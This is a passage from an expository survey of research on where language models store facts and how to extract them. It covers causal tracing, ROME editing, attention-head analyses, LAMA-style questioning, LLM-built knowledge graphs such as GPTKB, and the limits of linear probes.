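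Removing a property can also lead to the opposite error, because it can damage unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two more precise ones. With the original, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of three cases, so the damage wasn't evidence that the model uses the property. This didn't happen with either of the more precise procedures.

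These experiments concern grammar and entity types. Of the readouts described earlier, the closest equivalent for facts comes from Hernandez and colleagues, who changed a subject's hidden state and checked whether GPT-J gave a different object.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. It corrupts the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restores one hidden state at a time.

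The method runs the model three times. For example, given the prompt "Dylan works as a", the model might assign "songwriter" a probability of 0.60 in the first, normal run (the probabilities here are invented). In the second run, random noise added to the embedding of "Dylan" makes the name unrecognisable, and the probability falls to 0.05. The third run uses the same noise, but the experimenter replaces one hidden state, such as the one for "Dylan" after layer 15, with its value from the normal run. If the probability rises to 0.35, this hidden state has an effect of 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of how much each hidden state affects the prediction.

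In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Meng and colleagues traced recall mainly to early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the procedure on a toy model trained on artificial facts and found a larger effect for the first MLP layer than for the second. This is consistent with the original result, but a two-layer model provides little evidence about the middle layers of a larger network.

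Causal tracing shows that enough information to recover the answer passes through a particular hidden state, but a high effect doesn't necessarily mean that the fact is stored there. With a one-word subject such as "Dylan", restoring the embedding would undo all the damage and so have the largest possible effect, even though the embedding may only identify the name and later layers may supply the occupation.

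### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues therefore looked for confirmation by changing the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that converts keys into values, where a key identifies the subject and a value contains information about it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) illustrates it with an edit that makes a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". If W is the matrix, k the subject's key and v the desired new value, ROME adds a matrix Δ chosen so that

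(W + Δ)k ≈ v

In the simplest version, with a key of length 1, Δ is the column v − Wk multiplied by k as a row. Suppose W leaves every key unchanged, Dylan's key is (1, 0), and the model answers "songwriter" if the first component of the value is larger and "painter" if the second is. To turn Dylan into a painter, we set v = (0, 1). The matrix W + Δ then has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1):

| Subject | Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
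|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | (1, 0) | (1, 0), songwriter | (0, 1), painter |
| Picasso | (0, 1) | (0, 1), painter | (0, 1), painter |
| Cohen | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6), songwriter | (0, 1.4), painter |

Picasso is unaffected, but Cohen becomes a painter too because his key is similar to Dylan's. ROME accounts for the keys of other text to limit this side effect.

A good edit should carry over to other phrasings of the same fact and leave related subjects alone. ROME's edits did best on both counts at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLP layers there store facts. Ordinary fine-tuning was much less precise. In GPT-J, it always produced the desired new answer, but nearly 90% of the answers about related subjects were then wrong.

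Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, questioned whether being able to edit a fact at a layer shows that the fact is stored there. They compared tracing and editing for individual facts and found that the layer with the strongest tracing effect was generally not the best one to edit. Tracing and editing can agree on average, as in Meng and colleagues' results, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it.

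An edit can change the model's answer without replacing the original memory. For example, if layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "songwriter", an edit to layer 10 can subtract 5 and change the answer while layer 6 still contains the old fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can influence the answer, but not that the layer supplied the answer before the edit.

### Recall in three steps

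Causal tracing indicates where information about the subject matters, but not how the relation and the object come into it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divide recall into three steps. For "Dylan works as a", they are:

1. The MLP layers add information about Dylan to the hidden state of "Dylan", including attributes that this prompt doesn't ask for.
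2. Attention carries information about the relation, in this case from "works as", to the last token.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the hidden state of "Dylan" and pass it to the last token, which then predicts "songwriter".

Some experiments prevent one token from attending to another in selected layers. If blocking attention from the last token to the subject changes the answer only when done in the upper layers, the model must transfer the attribute in those layers.

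An attention matrix can't show the first step because MLP layers don't move information between tokens. It can show the second as large weights from the last token to the relation words. It shows only part of the third, since a large weight from the last token to "Dylan" shows where the information comes from but not what it is. The same weight could appear for "Dylan was born in", even though that prompt requires a different attribute. What a head extracts depends on its value and output matrices, which is why MAPS looks for relations there.

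This account largely conflicts with MaMa's view that attention matrices contain knowledge. If facts enter through the MLP layers, the attention matrices mainly record how the model retrieves them. But the three steps are a simplification. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) cites newer research in which several mechanisms at the subject, the relation words and the last token make additive contributions to the answer.

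### Where the relation becomes readable

Popovič and Färber looked for the second step in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. They gave each model a sentence with blanks for the two entities, asked it to fill them in, and recorded its internal quantities just before it produced the object. They then trained a linear probe to identify which of five relations was involved from these quantities, using five examples of each relation. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

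They recorded each attention head's contribution as the weighted sum of its value vectors, multiplied by the output matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of these same vectors, but the probe can also use their direction.

| What the probe saw | Accuracy, lowest to highest of the four models (%) |
|---|---|
| Hidden state after attention | 75.1–86.8 |
| Contributions of separate attention heads | 89.7–91.1 |
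| The same, but only from the subject's last token | 64.6–65.3 |
| Hidden state after the MLP layer | 80.4–86.4 |
| Head contributions passed through the MLP layer | 88.4–90.9 |
| The same, but only from the subject's last token | 71.6–74.0 |

Keeping the heads separate helps, which is another reason to doubt MaMa's averaging. Passing their contributions through the MLP layers improves the result little, if at all. The largest difference is between using what the heads collect from all tokens and using only what they collect from the subject. The subject alone gives about 65%, which is well above guessing, but much of the information about the relation must come from other words, as the three-step account predicts. Chizhikova and colleagues' results for BERT also suggested this.

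However, the model's input includes the whole sentence except the two entities, so it contains any words that express the relation. The probe may therefore be detecting a relation stated in the text, which the model may not have to recall. Popovič and Färber also don't intervene on the model. They trace the probe's decisions back to attention heads and tokens, but they emphasise that this explains the probe and not the model's own computation.

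### Swapping entities in attribution graphs

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026; first released November 2025) combine a readout with many interventions. They study Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using a cross-layer transcoder. This is a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers with about 2.5 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. An attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other and the model's answer.

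The graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has 1,182 features. To interpret them, Birardi and Paulo run the model on several related prompts and record where each feature responds. A feature that always responds to "Texas" goes into a group called Texas, and one that responds just before "Austin" goes into a group called Say (Austin). Their program sorted 458 features into eight such groups.

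The Texas group is especially relevant because the prompt never mentions Texas. The model seems to work out the state as a step toward finding the capital, and a program that links input words could not return that step.

To test whether the groups matter, they tried to swap one entity for another. For instance, they suppressed the features for one city, its state and the state's capital, and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. A swap succeeded if the model then named the new capital. They ran 44,596 interventions in four domains, and compared their groups with random features from the same layers:

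| Question | Pairs | Successful swaps with the groups (%) | With random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First name of the artist who made a painting | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

In a smaller test with Dallas as the target, the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 other states, and hand-labelled groups worked for 38. Around 100 features chosen by their influence on the answer, regardless of meaning, worked for only 6. The labels therefore capture something about the features that influence alone doesn't.

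The success rates are harder to interpret than the comparisons. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried changing the features for seven combinations of the starting entity, the intermediate entity and the answer, and counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. One combination changes only the answer features, but amplifying the "Austin" features until the model says "Austin" doesn't test whether it normally reaches that answer through Texas. They also amplified features by a factor of 20, and searched for a better factor if that failed. The comparison is fair because they ran a similar search for the random features, but such strong amplification shows more about how features can steer the model than about how the model uses them in a normal run.

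The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they can't show why an attention head attends to "Dallas" rather than another word. Attention was free to change during the swaps. This makes a successful swap more convincing, because the model has to produce the new answer even after any resulting changes in attention.

### Retrieving a fact from the prompt

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, October 2026) studies a simpler ability. The prompt contains a record with a website's name and its IP address (its numerical address on the internet), and the model has to copy one of the two. Since the answer is in the prompt, the task involves retrieval rather than recall, much like MaMa's extraction of triples from sentences that state them.

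The researchers tested five Qwen and Gemma models. They removed each attention head in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. For the most important heads, they also copied the head's output from the retrieval prompt into a prompt with the same record but a different question. If this makes the address more likely even though the question isn't about it, the head must carry information about the address. They discarded heads whose removal did as much harm to other tasks, such as arithmetic, and heads that responded to networking vocabulary alone.

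This left one to nine heads per model, out of 128 to 1,152. A linear classifier could tell from these heads' outputs, with at least 99.5% accuracy, whether the model was retrieving network information. On a separate collection of real internet records, the classifier's AUROC was at least 0.971.

Kadir and colleagues ranked the individual neurons in these heads, meaning the single components of each head's output, both by how much a neuron's activity reveals about the task, as a probe would, and by the effect of removing it. The two rankings agreed on the most important neuron in only one of the five models. Single-neuron classifiers also transferred poorly, with an AUROC below chance on the separate records in three models. The information in a head can therefore be reliable even if no single neuron in it is. The results come from one run per model, so the exact sets of heads and neurons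 may not be stable.

### Backup pathways and unnatural states

Kadir and colleagues suggest that their two rankings disagree because neurons are redundant, citing earlier studies in which several neurons carried the same fact and could compensate if one was lost. If removing a component has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Removing components in groups helps. Kadir and colleagues also ran a search that removes heads one at a time, each time choosing the head whose loss does the most further damage. But they limited this search to 30 heads that had already mattered on their own, so it could still miss two heads that fully replace each other.

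A successful intervention can also mislead by putting the model into a state that never occurs normally. Blocking attention can do this. In the attention row for "a" in "Dylan is a songwriter", the invented weights were 0.67 for "Dylan", 0.24 for "is" and 0.09 for "a". If we block attention to "Dylan", softmax raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. If the answer then changes, the cause might be the missing information about Dylan or the tripled weights on the other words.

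Setting a head's output to zero can have the same problem. If one component of the output is normally between 4 and 6, zero is an extreme value, and later layers may react to it in ways unrelated to the head's usual role. Adding noise to a name or amplifying a feature twentyfold also produces activations far from any that occurred in training. Jain and Wallace similarly acknowledge that their alternative weights may be ones the attention layer would hardly ever produce.

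Taking the replacement from another real prompt is usually better. We could run "Picasso works as a", copy one head's output at the last token into the run for "Dylan works as a", and check whether "painter" becomes more likely. The copied output is one the head produces on real text, and general damage to the model is unlikely to cause a shift towards Picasso's occupation in particular. The combination is still artificial because the rest of the network is processing the Dylan prompt.

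An intervention also requires a test in which the model has to predict the fact, and MaMa's setup doesn't provide one. After "Dylan is a songwriter", GPT-2 probably predicts a full stop or a word like "who", so changing the attention weight between "songwriter" and "Dylan" can't reveal much about how the model recalls the occupation. With BERT, one could replace "songwriter" with the mask token, block the mask's attention to "Dylan", and see whether the prediction changes.

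## Facts obtained by questioning the model, compared with internal readouts

The simplest way to get a fact from a model is to ask for it. Researchers have built large knowledge graphs from models' answers without looking at attention matrices or hidden states. Questioning also works on commercial models, where internal readouts are impossible because the developers keep the weights secret.

### Filling in the blank

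LAMA, the 2019 benchmark that Wang and colleagues contrasted with MaMa, uses statements that leave out the object, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model has to supply the object, whereas the sentences MaMa reads already include it. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues count a fact as known if the model ranks the right word first.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation in Google-RE, a set of facts about births and deaths, and T-REx, a set of facts from Wikidata. They also used commonsense statements from ConceptNet, such as "Ravens can ___", and rewrote 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. In the table, the last three columns are percentages, and the "most common object" column is the score for always choosing a relation's most frequent answers. The extraction program read Wikipedia sentences that state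 the facts and was given generous help matching names to entities.

| Facts | Relations | Number of facts | BERT Large | Most common object | Extraction program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 3 | 5,527 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 2 | 937 | 74.5 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 34.2 | 23.9 | 33.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 24.3 | 22.0 | 36.7 |
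| T-REx, all | 41 | 34,039 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 |
| ConceptNet | 16 | 11,458 | 19.2 | 4.8 | – |
| SQuAD | – | 305 | 17.4 | – | – |

BERT Large does very well on one-to-one relations such as countries and capitals, but only two of the relations tested are of this kind. On many-to-many relations, it is barely better than always guessing the same answer. Some of the answers marked wrong there may be correct. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the expected answer was Uganda and BERT's first choice was India, which is also correct. LAMA removes other correct objects from the ranking only if they are in its data.

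Even when BERT is wrong, its answer is usually of the right type. For example, its top five answers for the profession of Paul Toungui, a politician, were lawyer, journalist, teacher, doctor and physician. Petroni and colleagues also found that accuracy rises with how often the object appears in BERT's training text (a correlation of 0.20) but not with how often the subject does (−0.05). This is what we would expect if some correct answers are guesses at common words.

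Some LAMA prompts contain their own answer. In "London Jazz Festival is located in ___", for example, the missing object is London. The benchmark also includes only single-token objects, and the blank is never the relation, because a relation can have many correct wordings.

### Graphs from completed sentences

*Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction* (Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi, 2021) builds graphs from LAMA's fill-in-the-blank statements. It puts the model's top answer into each blank and uses a parser to extract triples from the completed sentence. If the model fills the blank in "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" with "Newton", the triple (theory of relativity, developed by, Newton) enters its graph. The model contributes one word per sentence, and the sentence and the parser determine the rest. The paper describes LAMA's approach as "attention-based",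 but LAMA uses only the predicted words.

They trained a small RoBERTa from scratch and extracted a graph after 1, 3, 5 and 7 passes through its training text. For statements about places of birth, the approximate number of changes needed to turn its graph into that of the standard RoBERTa fell from 141.25 to 135, 130.5 and 121.5. This number measures similarity to another model's answers, not accuracy. Part of the early progress was grammatical. On the SQuAD statements, 23 of 40 objects in the new triples were words like "in" and "the" after one pass, compared with 9 of 40 after three.

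The distances are unreliable. The standard BERT was 16.5 changes from RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was 28.5. But a manual calculation in the paper's appendix, for the same statements, gives 287 for BERT and 272 for DistilBERT, which reverses their order.

### Cockroaches larger than horses

Questions can also test a relation between two given things. One small experiment used GPT-2 to compare organisms by size. For each pair, it averaged GPT-2's scores for several phrasings of "A are larger than B", including "B are smaller than A", then did the same with A and B swapped. The higher average determined the direction of the link in the graph.

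GPT-2 correctly ranked bacteria and amoebas as smaller than other organisms, and whales as larger than everything except horses and cockroaches. But it ranked cockroaches and moths above nearly all other animals, possibly because people rarely mention an animal's size unless it is unusual, as when they write about killing a massive cockroach. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and GPT-2 might assign some of the sentences a higher probability for reasons unrelated to size.

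There is a reasonable case for judging a model's knowledge by such output, because people use language models by reading what they write, and we can check written statements against the world. Establishing what an internal state means, or whether it amounts to a belief, is much harder. If GPT-2 outputs the claim that cockroaches are larger than horses, the claim misleads the reader whatever the hidden states contain. But for someone who wants to fix the error, it matters whether GPT-2 lacks the information or contains it but doesn't use it, which the output alone can't show.

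### Searching for pairs of entities

*BertNet* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2022) has the model generate both entities, whereas LAMA starts with a known subject. The user describes a relation with one prompt, such as "The potential risk of A is B", and a few example pairs, such as (eating candy, tooth decay). A paraphrasing program then rewrites the prompt until there are at least ten versions.

For a subject s, an object o and a prompt p, the score is

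f(s, o, p) = ⅔ log P(s, o | p) + ⅓ min{log P(s | p), log P(o | p, s)}

The first term favours pairs that are likely together, and the second penalises pairs in which one member is unlikely. In an invented example, one pair has probabilities of 0.1 for the subject and 0.2 for the object, and another has 0.5 and 0.04. Both have a joint probability of 0.02, but with natural logarithms the first scores −3.38 and the second −3.68, so the more balanced pair ranks higher.

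A pair's final score is an average over all prompts, weighted toward those that better fit the user's examples. RoBERTa has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so there are 2.5 billion possible pairs even if every entity is a single token. Hao and colleagues therefore use the second term to select candidates and compute the full score only for those.

Three people judged each resulting triple, and it counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. These are the results for RoBERTa Large on 12 relations written for the study, such as "A is capable of, but not good at, B":

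| Prompts | Triples judged correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt optimised automatically with AutoPrompt | 33 |
| One prompt written by a person | 60 |
| Best paraphrase | 69 |
| All paraphrases, weighted | 73 |

The model is the same in every row, so the 13-point gain over the human prompt comes entirely from changing the prompt. Accuracy also depends on how many triples the search returns. On 20 relations from ConceptNet, it was 88% for the top 6,700 triples and 55% for 230,000.

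This makes it difficult to compare models. DistilBERT reached 67% and BERT Base 63%, even though DistilBERT was distilled from BERT Base. Hao and colleagues suggest that compression removed noise. That may be so, but the percentages only measure the accuracy of each model's highest-ranked triples. BERT Base could have stored more facts and still ranked them less well.

### A graph of 38 million triples

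GPTKB is a much larger project that doesn't need a list of relations. It starts by prompting a model for triples about one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The objects that are entities become the next subjects, and the process repeats. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that the first run, which used GPT-4o-mini, produced 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later run that produced about 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

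These versions largely identified entities by name, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* became one entity. The latest version, from *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), gives every entity a short description. When a new triple mentions Munich, a model compares it with the descriptions of up to five similar entities and classifies Munich as one of them or as a new entity. GPT-5.1 supplied the facts and descriptions, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini did the matching. The run took 70 days, cost $6,992 and produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. The new graph lists 30 members of the Eurozone, which actually has 21, whereas using names alone would have produced 365.

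Human judges with access to web evidence rated 94.5% of 200 sampled triples as true, and a language model that could search the web rated 92.8% of 1,000 as true. Both the human judges and the language model also saw a description of each triple's subject. A companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that the language model's figure falls to 80.0% without the description. Ambiguous names probably explain much of the drop. Still, GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions, so the higher figures apply to triples accompanied by GPT-5.1's own explanation of their subjects.

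Checking triples on the web also identifies correct facts that Wikidata lacks. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata. Human judges verified that 90.5% of such entities exist.

None of these figures measures how many facts GPT-5.1 stores but didn't list. The size of such a graph partly reflects how long the model's answers tend to be. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.1 returned a median of 47 triples per entity, GPT-5-mini 33 and GPT-5-nano 8. GPT-5-nano's triples were slightly more accurate than GPT-5.1's (86.5% against 83.5%), so it may have stopped well before listing all the facts it stores.

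### Is a score from questions a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues found alternative templates that worked better than their own for some relations in LAMA. They concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on a model's knowledge. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the first GPTKB paper, makes the same argument about its own prompts.

Questioning can miss facts the model knows, but its score is a lower bound on knowledge only if the correct answers come from knowledge. A template that prompts BERT to name the most common object of a relation raises the score without showing that BERT knows anything about the subjects. On many-to-many relations, BERT Large beats the constant guess by only 2.3 points, so the true amount of knowledge could be well below its 24.3% score. Trying many templates and keeping the best can make this worse, because the best one may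 just produce the luckiest guesses. Questions therefore need the same constant-guess baseline as internal readouts.

### Answers a model recognises but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, examined whether models store facts that questions fail to bring out. They define knowledge through ranking. For one question, they form every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, and compute

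K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

This formula works with any method of scoring answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model responds "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer.

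One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, which evidently confused Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
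| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones.

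The full study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. The probe had a higher K than the best external score for every model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50), but the difference ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

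In 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always included among the candidates, accuracy was 32.0%.

The design favours the probe, which was trained on about 2,000 other questions, whereas the external scores had no training. The probe could have learned general signs of a good answer, such as how uncertain the model is. Gekhman and colleagues reply that ranking many answers to the same question tests knowledge much better than judging single statements. This is plausible, but training a classifier on the external scores would have made the comparison fairer.

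The choice of candidates also affects the scores. The wrong answers are ones the model tends to generate, but the researchers often had to add the right answer by hand because the model never produced it. Ranking answers by their probability of being generated will almost inevitably place these right answers low. The "True" question is less affected, and it was the best external score in every case. Asking a model to check an answer therefore recovers some of the facts that it fails to produce.

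The definition also requires an internal score to beat every possible external one, but the study could test only three, with a single phrasing of each question. BertNet gained a lot from paraphrases, so better questions might narrow the gap.

### Both methods on the same facts

Hernandez and colleagues also used both a readout and questioning on the same model. Their linear formula missed many facts that GPT-J could state, but it often recovered the truth when a misleading prompt made GPT-J repeat a falsehood. Their main test excluded facts that GPT-J gets wrong, so it couldn't identify facts that only the formula recovers. The probe in *Inside-Out* could identify such facts, but it needs candidate answers, so it can't produce a triple by itself.

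A fuller comparison would ask an open model about each fact in several phrasings, apply the readout to inputs that don't state the fact, and count the facts found by both methods, by only one, and by neither. Overall accuracies don't show this overlap, because two methods that each get 50 of 100 facts right could have found the same 50 or entirely different ones. The facts that only the readout finds would be the most interesting, but this group would also include lucky guesses and answers that a probe learned in training, so the constant-guess and untrained-model controls should be applied to it separately.

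MaMa's search can't be used in this comparison as it stands, because it needs the object in the sentence. Under the ranking definition of knowledge, however, one could run the search on "Dylan is a songwriter", "Dylan is a plumber" and "Dylan is a dentist", and check whether the path through the attention matrix scores higher for the true sentence. Averaging over many people and occupations would give a value of K for attention weights, which one could compare directly with the model's own answers. A K near one half would mean that the search doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones.

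## The argument that a few readable features leave others out

Each internal readout covers only a small part of a model. MaMa reads the last layer's attention weights, the linear formula reads one hidden state, and MAPS reads the value and output matrices of attention heads. This invites an objection that applies to all of them:

1. A readout fixes in advance which internal quantities it reads and what form its answers can take.
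2. A model may represent the same matter in other quantities, or in a form the readout can't express.
3. An empty or tidy result therefore doesn't show that the model contains nothing else.

The first premise is true of any procedure anyone could write down. The second is only a claim about what a model may do, so the argument's strength depends on finding real cases. The conclusion is fairly modest, since it doesn't imply that the readout's answers are wrong or that an empty result is worthless.

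A readout's failure to return a fact is better evidence that the model doesn't know it if the readout returns most facts the model does know. We can estimate how often it returns known facts for GPT-J because Hernandez and colleagues tested their linear formula only on facts that the model gets right. The formula matched the model on 88% of capitals and 6% of CEOs. Suppose we give GPT-J a 50% chance of knowing some fact, and the formula then fails to return it. Assuming the formula never returns a fact the model doesn't know, the chance falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 1) = 11% for a capital, but barely changes for a CEO, at 0.94/(0.94 + 1) = 48%.

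### Bricman on other methods and his own

Bricman, who built a hierarchy of concepts from clouds of BERT's hidden states, doesn't raise this objection when he compares his method with that of Wang and colleagues in his thesis. He calls their technique effective, and the only difference he points out is that it is limited to text, whereas clouds of hidden states could also come from a model of images or sound.

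He is more critical of his own method. It summarises each cloud as an ellipsoid, but he found that some clouds, such as the one for "earth", look nothing like one. It also compares two clouds by averaging 768 numbers, although he suspects that the full set contains information about relations other than abstraction. Finally, the readout can only find senses that appear in its texts, and "property" mostly means real estate in one collection and a characteristic in another.

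The thesis also describes a trade-off between explanations that reflect a model's actual processing and explanations that people can understand. Only one of the four terms in the score for its graphs depends on BERT, while the others penalise clutter. When the penalty on links was too low, the search returned a graph crowded with them. The published graphs would therefore be tidy even if BERT's own organisation of these concepts were not.

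Bricman's *Hypothesis Subspace*, a 2022 sequence of Alignment Forum posts, collects proposals for making AI systems act on human values. One proposal borrows two terms from machine translation, where a translation is adequate if it captures the meaning and fluent if it reads naturally. A translation of a model's internal states into human terms could be perfectly fluent and still miss most of what those states represent. This comes close to the omission argument, but it concerns translation in general rather than attention matrices in particular. Bricman's complaint about most existing transparency tools is instead that they try to explain a model after training rather than make the model itself easier to understand.

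Other researchers have stated parts of the argument more directly. Garg and colleagues objected that following the largest attention weight discards other relations between the same two entities. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the hidden states. This is a formal version of the argument, because the hidden states may contain information that a low-scoring probe missed.

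### One attention head outvoted by eleven

Averaging attention heads can hide a relation even when the readout is taken from the right place. Wang and colleagues explain their search with the sentence "Dylan was born in Minnesota" and, for simplicity, the weights of a single attention head. The actual search averages the weights of all the heads in the last layer, which can change the result.

Take the sentence "Dylan, a songwriter, was born in Minnesota" and a layer with twelve attention heads. Suppose one head specialises in linking people to what happened to them. From "Dylan", it gives "born" a weight of 0.90 and the first comma 0.05. The other eleven give "born" 0.02 and the comma 0.15 (all of these numbers are invented). The averages are

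"born": (0.90 + 11 × 0.02)/12 = 0.093

comma: (0.05 + 11 × 0.15)/12 = 0.142

so the search prefers the comma. A stronger specialist wouldn't help. Even if it gave "born" a weight of 1 and the comma nothing, the comma would still win by 0.138 to 0.102. With 16 heads per layer, as in BERT Large, and the original weights, the gap widens to 0.144 against 0.075.

Taking the largest weight instead of the average would recover "born" here, by 0.90 to 0.15. But if one of the other heads always gave 0.95 to the next word, this method would select the comma again. This may partly explain why averaging did better in Wang and colleagues' tests. Both methods discard information about which head each weight came from. The probe that Clark and colleagues trained avoids this by learning how much each head should count, but it needs labelled examples, and it can learn to use only the heads that help predict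 those labels.

### Features that don't lie along one direction

Many readouts assume that a model represents a property as a direction in its hidden states, so that a linear probe can detect it. Negation provides a simple case where this fails. Suppose a hidden state has one component for whether a sentence contains "not" and another for whether the occupation in the sentence is really Dylan's:

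| Sentence | Contains "not" | Occupation matches | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan is a songwriter | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Dylan is a plumber | 0 | 0 | no |
| Dylan is not a songwriter | 1 | 1 | no |
| Dylan is not a plumber | 1 | 0 | yes |

A sentence is true if exactly one of the two components is 1 (an exclusive-or). A linear probe fails here, as it did with the swapped pairs of people and occupations, because its scores for the two true sentences have the same sum as its scores for the two false ones. It can classify at most three of the four correctly.

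The hidden state still determines the answer completely. A later layer might compute whether the sentence is true and store the result along its own direction, and a linear probe would then work at that layer. So a failed linear probe may only mean that the model hasn't yet combined the two pieces at the layer being probed.

This example is artificial, but Engels and colleagues found a real departure from the one-direction picture in 2024, in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the representations of the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in the right order, and so do those of the months. With seven evenly spaced days, the coordinates would be

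| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A readout that uses only the first coordinate can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday or Thursday from Friday. It would detect something related to weekdays but miss the circle. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the answers changed accordingly, so the models seem to use the circle for this kind of calculation.

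Linear methods can still handle some tasks on circular features. A linear probe given both coordinates can identify every day, because a straight line can separate each corner of a heptagon from the others. Moving one day ahead is a rotation, which a single matrix can perform, so the linear formula of Hernandez and colleagues could in principle capture "the day after". It would have more trouble with "n days after", because the angle depends on n and no single matrix works for every n.

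### More features than dimensions

A hidden state in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, but a model of general text presumably needs to represent many more than 768 properties. The usual explanation is that it uses superposition, representing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. For example, the toy model of Franco and colleagues had to fit 20 features into 10 dimensions.

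Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are evenly spaced, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we take the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction and treat negative results as zero. If only the first feature is active, the hidden state is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. We can still tell which features are active, but both readings are too low. If all three are active, their directions cancel out, so the hidden state is (0, 0) and all three readings are 0.

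This arrangement works well as long as only a few features are active at once, which is plausible for language because most sentences have nothing to do with Dylan, enzymes or Minnesota. But it causes two problems for readouts. A single component of the hidden state mixes several features, so components are confusing to examine one at a time. And methods that return perpendicular directions, such as singular value decomposition, can't return more directions than there are dimensions. In GPT-2 small, an attention head's query and key matrices have only 64 singular directions with non-zero singular values, so if the head responds to more than 64 features, some must share a direction.

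### What a triple can't express

A readout limited to triples would leave things out even if it had access to every number inside a model. Wang and colleagues give several examples in their benchmark's sample output.

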